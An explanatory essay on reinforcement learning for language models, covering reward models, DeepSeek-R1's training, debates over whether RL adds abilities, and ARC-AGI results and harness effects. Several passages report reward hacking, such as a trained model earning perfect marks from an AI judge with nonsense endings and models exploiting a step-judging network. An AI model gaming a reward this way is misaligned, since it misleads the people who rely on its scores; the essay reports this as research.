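A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities serve as predictions in pretraining and as a policy in RL, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The weight changes in the two stages are therefore closely related. For a piece of text y, they follow these directions:

$$\text{pretraining: }\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\qquad\qquad \text{RL: }\ A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

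In pretraining, the text y comes from the data, and each step makes it more likely. In RL, the model writes y itself, and the advantage A is the reward minus a baseline. Training makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. RL can therefore reinforce an answer that appears nowhere in the training data, but only if the model happens to write it.

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Such a base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning on sample conversations turns it into an assistant. Andrej Karpathy,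 an early OpenAI researcher, recalled in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, being surprised that a base model could become conversational so quickly and still keep its knowledge.

### Learning a reward from preferences

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect answer or mark one consistently. RL from human preferences uses such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a score. If x is the prompt, y<sub>w</sub> the preferred answer and y<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, the usual pairwise loss is:

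$$\ell=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here r is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference.

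RL then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a number β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1 and β is 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

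A language model can also judge the answers used to train a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, the assistant version of the base model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

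A reward model closely resembles the discriminator in generative adversarial distillation, which uses the same loss and always treats the teacher's answer as the preferred one. But a reward model learns from judgments of quality, so it can score a new answer above every example it learned from. The discriminator's labels record where each answer came from, so it gives higher scores to answers that resemble the teacher's. Developers also usually keep the reward model fixed during RL, while a discriminator keeps training.

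A fixed reward model is easier to exploit. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without real improvement. Karpathy described an extreme case where a language model judged mathematics solutions. The model being trained suddenly got perfect marks for solutions that started sensibly and ended in "dhdhdhdh". Developers can add such nonsense to the judge's training data, but Karpathy pointed out that the new judge would have other weaknesses.

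### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rewards from an automatic check

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, so developers don't need a reward model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, tested how far such verifiable rewards could take a base model without any fine-tuning on worked examples. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

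1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. A correct result earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning between the required markers.
3. For each question, GRPO subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divided the result by their standard deviation.
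4. The update made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with a limit on how much one update could change them.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek uses the group's average as the baseline, so it doesn't need to train a critic as large as the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

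Training ran for 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, accuracy with one answer per question rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the human competitors' average. The *Nature* version of the paper and the revised preprint both give these numbers. The 71.0% given in some accounts comes from an earlier version.

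The model's answers also grew longer during training, though the reward did not favour length. The model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. These are good examples of abilities that appear because they help to earn a simple reward, as *Reward is enough* predicted. But the model had earlier training to build on, and the reward covered only questions with known answers or tests.

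R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly on general requests. DeepSeek therefore started again from the same base model and alternated fine-tuning with RL to produce R1. The table shows the results Guo and colleagues report after each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests over a baseline model's.

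| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL alone) | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| After RL focused on reasoning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| After RL with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

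RL with automatic checks raised the score on AIME, a mathematics test, by 15 points but the AlpacaEval score by less than 6. The last stage, which added rewards for preferences, raised AlpacaEval more than AIME. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics without improving much at ordinary requests, which is a problem for the idea that a reward in one area will produce general ability. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that human preferences suit RL less well because they are subjective.

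### Why RL needs a pretrained start

AlphaZero started with random weights, but a language model trained this way would almost never earn a reward. Suppose a correct answer needs only three particular tokens, and an untrained network picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would succeed about once in 125 trillion attempts. R1-Zero's training run included 5.3 million attempts, so the untrained network would need over 20 million runs of that length to expect one success. But a base model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

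Karpathy had encountered the same obstacle years earlier in OpenAI's Universe project, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it received rewards too rarely to learn. He said developers now train such agents successfully because they start from a language model. Pretraining thus solves much of the exploration problem that weakened the case for learning from reward alone.

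Some pretrained networks aren't a good enough starting point for RL. Guo and colleagues report that RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME to their early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose long answers became repetitive. Models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but another of their experiments suggests that size isn't the only factor. After the same kind of RL, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. The version that its own developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

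DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up its reasoning habits from other AI systems. The Qwen2-Math experiment also helps address this doubt, because Qwen2-Math-7B came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and can't have copied that model's reasoning. It was still trained on a lot of human mathematics, however. Neither experiment supports Silver's hope that an agent can reach such abilities without human knowledge.

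### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them reliable

If a base model already solves a problem once in fifty tries, RL may only make it succeed more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the model solves the problem at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose a base model can solve 95% of the problems in a test, each with a 2% chance per try, and can't solve the rest. After RL, it can solve only 80% of the problems, but each with an 80% chance per try.

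| | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 94% |
| After RL | 64% | 80% |

The tuned model is far better in ordinary use. But the base model overtakes it when each gets about 90 tries at a problem, because the base model can solve some problems that the tuned model no longer can.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

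| Steps of RL | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four more. It also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's reasoning on two problems that Yue and colleagues examined. They concluded that RL made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did increase the number of problems the learning model could solve.

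Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess and checked the reasoning on the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these, and at least five of the solutions included a correct line of reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

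Still, these results don't show that RL can't go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and the models trained with all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, an easier test. On the competition problems, three of the six did. The differences were at most about a percentage point, which is weak evidence of new abilities but doesn't show a loss. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia have argued that it does. They report that a model trained with ProRL, a method that trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks, finds solutions that the base model fails to find even with many tries.

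Several 2026 papers suggest why both sides can point to evidence. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made a noticeable share of them solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems as training went on. A lower pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. When the updates came only from the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

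*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL improves only the separate steps of a solution. As in the earlier example of 20-step problems, a modest improvement in each step greatly raises the chance of a complete solution. With 40 steps, going from 80% to 95% accuracy per step raises that chance from about one in 7,500 to 13%. The model still uses only the kinds of steps it learned in pretraining, but it can now solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before, which is a real gain in ability when measured by what a system can do.

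This mechanism still needs some problems that the model can already solve, because the model gets no training signal from a question if all its answers are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Evidence from the networks' internal workings is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end, and treats them as new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's final output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible because a network could gain a few features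 and still represent arithmetic errors in the same way.

On balance, most of the measured improvement comes from reliability, and RL extends what a model can do mainly by making long chains of familiar steps succeed. Reliability matters a great deal in practice because a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. On AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, a model without this kind of RL, from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer.

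### How little each attempt teaches

Karpathy's main complaint is that RL extracts very little information from each attempt. A model may write thousands of tokens, but the reward is a single number at the end, which training applies to every token. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". If the model tries wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, RL reinforces those too.

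In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. In pretraining, every token is a target, and each carries about 2.8 bits at the loss that the scaling law predicts for Chinchilla. A pretraining text of 8,793 tokens therefore carries roughly 25,000 bits.

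The blind alleys do less harm than his description suggests, because the model also learns from failed attempts. In the example of four correct answers out of 16, suppose that half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones contain the same useless detour. The two correct answers reinforce the detour by 2 × 1.73 and the six wrong ones discourage it by 6 × 0.58, so the effects cancel. With few attempts, the effects usually don't cancel as exactly, and the detour is reinforced or discouraged by chance. RL can learn which steps matter, but it needs many attempts.

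To remedy this, DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged the steps. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaZero's, but text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a value network accurate enough to guide the search.

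Karpathy contrasted this with a person who solves a problem and then reviews which parts went well. He had seen papers that tried to give models a similar ability, but none that had convincingly worked at the scale of a leading laboratory. He still considers RL a clear advance on imitation because it can find solutions no person would have thought of. He mainly objects to its inefficiency, which matters most for work that takes months and succeeds or fails once, such as starting a business, because nobody can run 16 copies of it and compare the results.

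### What the combined systems can do

Agents built on language models now do well on many tasks that can be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In both cases, the agents could try many changes and keep those that improved the score.

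Two of the best-known measures of progress have the same restriction. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours.

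That doesn't mean it can do everything a professional can do in eight hours, since METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The estimate also becomes unreliable once a model solves nearly all the tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where it starts to fail. A high score on either measure is strong evidence that a system can solve well-defined problems, but weak evidence that it can choose a good problem or recognise when its approach is wrong.

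Kirgis and colleagues tested those abilities more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

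They rejected both, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

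The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with ideas similar to the original authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their language model budget unspent.

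Feedback from an AI reviewer didn't solve the problem. The reviewer rejected the agents' drafts every time and raised many of the points that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. If such a reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train agents with RL. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether their reviewer could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

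Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. But the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or set of tools. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

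## Solving new problems from few examples

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering well but judged unfamiliar questions badly. Critics of deep learning have made a related objection since the 1980s. They argue that neural networks only interpolate, doing well on problems that lie among their training examples and badly on problems outside them, and that they need far more examples than people do. A system could have either fault without the other. It might solve entirely new problems but only after an enormous amount of training, or learn a task from very few examples but never solve problems outside it.

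### Networks that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, illustrates the first part with his own 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, so an input of 1100 (12) should have produced an output of 1100. All the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 1111 (15), a network would answer 1110 (14). Adding more units and layers didn't help.

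Backpropagation explains the failure. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was 0 in every example. The slope for a weight is proportional to the value coming into it, so the weights from that input never changed. The target for the last output was also always 0, so the network learned to produce 0 there. "Copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. A person would choose the first rule, but nothing in the training favoured it.

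### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus thought this failure was behind most of his ten concerns about deep learning. He did not think the mathematics was flawed, and most of his headings include the words "thus far", so it is fair to reassess the concerns. The table's verdicts on how well they have held up are judgements based on the evidence in this section and earlier ones.

| Concern in 2018 | State in late 2026 |
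|---|---|
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause | largely answered |
| Struggles with inferences that a text leaves unstated | largely answered |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | largely answered |
| Needs huge amounts of data | partly answered |
| Transfers poorly to slightly different situations | partly answered |
| Does not separate causes from correlations | partly answered |
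| Assumes a stable world | mostly open |
| Is not transparent | mostly open |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | mostly open |
| Is hard to engineer with, because it offers no guarantees | mostly open |

Pretraining on text did the most to answer the first three complaints. Marcus believed that nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions routinely. He also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. His example was the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21, which a person can use after hearing the definition once. A language model can do the same if the definition is in its prompt, but only after training on a huge amount of text, so pretraining only partly answers the complaint about data.

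His evidence on transfer came from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a successor to DQN failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The best agents of 2026 can work out games they have never played, and they learn what causes what by acting and watching the result. Those games are small and follow fixed rules, so the table lists transfer and causation as only partly answered.

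The concerns about trust have held up best. In one test Marcus cites, adding a single irrelevant sentence to a text cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. Today's systems are much harder to mislead that way, but KataGo's blunders and the research agent's hasty conclusion that no signal existed are failures of the same general kind.

Brenden Lake and three colleagues made the argument more constructively in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They attributed people's fast learning to causal models of the world, an early grasp of physics and of other minds, and compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts. Compositionality is the easiest of these to test in isolation.

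### One new verb

Lake and Baroni (2017) built such a test, called SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. "Jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Anyone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can also carry out "jump twice".

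Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading design for translation. Trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. Even when trained on a random 4%, accuracy was about 93%. In the harder test, the training set included every combination of the other verbs, but "jump" appeared only on its own. The network that did best overall got 0.08% of the new "jump" commands right, and the best result from any design was 1.2%.

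In the same test with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%. The network did better because turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so it had seen the action in many contexts. It had seen jumping only in response to the word "jump". Its internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Accuracy with "jump" rose to 38.3% after the network had seen eight different combinations with the word and to 88.4% after 32, whereas a person would hardly need one.

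Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the training data may not have shown the network that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", which is why they ran the version with extra examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for, and that networks that do well on it can do badly when translating the actions back into commands. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed*, a 2019 review and test of the question, reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

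### Training a network to combine

Six years later, the same two researchers reported a success. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used an ordinary transformer and changed only what it practised. Instead of one large set of commands, the network got a stream of small tasks, each with its own invented language:

1. A program makes up a grammar at random, with new meanings for the words.
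2. The network receives some example instructions with their correct outputs, and a new instruction that combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way.
3. It produces an output, and gradient descent adjusts the weights.
4. The next task has a different grammar, so remembering the old meanings is useless.

The only skill that helps in every task is inferring the meanings of words from a few examples and combining them. During the test, the network's weights were frozen, so it had to learn a new language from only the examples in its input.

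Twenty-five people who took the same kind of test, with 14 examples and 10 new instructions, gave the correct output 80.7% of the time. The transformer was correct 82.4% of the time when it picked answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always chose its most likely answer, it got everything right in the best training run. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because its training deliberately included such mistakes. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni repeatedly shuffled the meanings of the words during training, and the error rate on new uses of "jump" fell below 1%. Devitt reported in New York University's summary of the work that both the people and the small transformer outperformed GPT-4, the leading language model at the time.

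This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to generalise systematically, because the transformer had none. The earlier networks had failed at least partly because nothing in their training required the skill. But a program generated the grammars behind the tasks, so the rules came from the training data instead of the network's design. The benchmarks also mostly tested new words and new combinations of words, not new kinds of sentence. Children don't get a stream of invented languages to practise on, so we can infer little from the result about how people acquire the skill.

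### Where symbols belong

Marcus recommended hybrids in which deep learning handles perception and a symbolic system handles abstraction and inference. A symbolic formula such as force equals mass times acceleration works for any values, including ones nobody has tried, whereas his networks could not generalize this way to odd numbers.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is a hybrid of this kind. A network proposes steps of a mathematical proof in a formal language called Lean, and the Lean program checks whether each step is valid. The network learned by RL from proofs that passed the check. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits a general language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving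 the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

AlphaProof supports Marcus's view that formal tools are useful, since a network alone cannot guarantee that a proof is correct. But its symbolic part is a separate program, so it does not support building symbols into the network. Language models can also produce symbols themselves, as ordinary text. Many researchers in the AAAI survey expected reasoning to depend heavily on symbolic techniques. They could therefore be right about the system as a whole even if the network inside it has no symbols built in.

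### Puzzles that nobody has practised

SCAN tests one kind of generalisation in a very simple setting. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which follow from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, are meant to make every problem new. In the first two versions, each task includes a few example pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move every shape down until it hits something.

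According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, which combines several rules. More than 400 untrained people helped establish that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were solvable.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and relied on ideas everyone has, such as that objects persist, collide or fall. To make success by luck unlikely, they also required that a player acting at random solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

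| Benchmark | Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | program search with hand-written building blocks | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | competition entry with test-time training | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 2025 | NVARC, a competition entry with 4 billion parameters | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
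| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In test-time training, a network trains briefly on the few examples in a task before it answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, reports 55.5% for the 2024 competition's best entry, slightly higher than the foundation's figure. It also notes that competition entries had limited computing power, so comparing NVARC's 24% with Claude's 90.4% isn't a fair comparison of methods. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both older versions, at a cost per task that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, describes as negligible.

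Scores on the third version mean something different because they depend on how many actions a player needs. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to system actions, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and a system needs 20, the system gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as the human baseline, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. The models of March 2026, which averaged 0.5%, therefore achieved almost nothing.

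Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but he gives no calculation.

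### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a much lower one, 62.7%. Both are correct, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves, and determines what earlier information the model can still see on its next turn.

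ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

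| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The higher scores are also cheaper, since a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Sol improved with OpenAI's settings too, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. That 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Claude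 Opus 5's 30.2% either, because Opus 5 was scored on the private games, which are harder.

A harness can inflate a score. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it used a harness built by researchers who could see some of the public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked on the first game but not on the second.

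The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July 2026 Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that "are available to all API users", as long as developers report the settings and the cost. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do in normal use. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows that Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down than at playing when it can remember.

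### How new the games were

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes help explain how. It described each game in a compact code of its own, which recorded the positions of objects, the rules, and plans such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. When ARC Prize also let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is the kind of symbol manipulation that Marcus wanted, but a network produced the symbols as text.

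It is still unclear whether the games were as new to the models as they were to the people. The test tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were private, but a developer could generate millions of similar tasks, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that passed a check. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours.

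The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. Witness is one small benchmark and the test was of a different model, but Astra may also have been trained on similar games, since OpenAI released it after the format became public too.

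### What Chollet still thinks is missing

Chollet has changed his criticism of language models in response to new results. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, still argues that a language model without extended reasoning can only memorise and interpolate. But it accepts that models trained to reason at length, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024, have some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. It argues that they reason well only where the underlying model already knows the subject and answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning has no such limit.

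The contrast is overstated, because people also reason much better about subjects they know, but it is still testable. If it is right, models will keep improving wherever companies pay for data and automatic checks, and improve much less elsewhere.

In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet also reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the model a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and most of what people do has none of these. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended invention and self-improvement. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 28 October 2026) adds that OpenAI had not published a GDPval result for Astra, so it was unclear whether the model met the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

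### What it took to get there

Astra's results are a fairly good answer to one part of the old objection. At least in small worlds with fixed rules, a system built on deep learning can solve new problems with about as little experience of each as a person needs.

They don't resolve the complaint about data. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on that year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable within a single game, but the measure doesn't count what the player learned beforehand or the computation between moves. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is not among the strongest models of 2026, was pretrained on roughly 5,000 times as much text.

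Running the models is expensive too. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game across the 55 games in the private test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

By Chollet's definition, a system is less intelligent if it needs more prior knowledge and experience to reach the same skill, so Astra could equal people at every game and still be much less intelligent than they are. Defenders of deep learning can reply that people needed long preparation too, because evolution shaped the infant brain over hundreds of millions of years, and that developers pretrain a model only once and can then use it for everything. This reply works if pretraining does prepare a model for everything. If each unfamiliar field needs its own data, practice problems and automatic checks, developers have to train the model again for each field, and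 in some fields the data don't exist.

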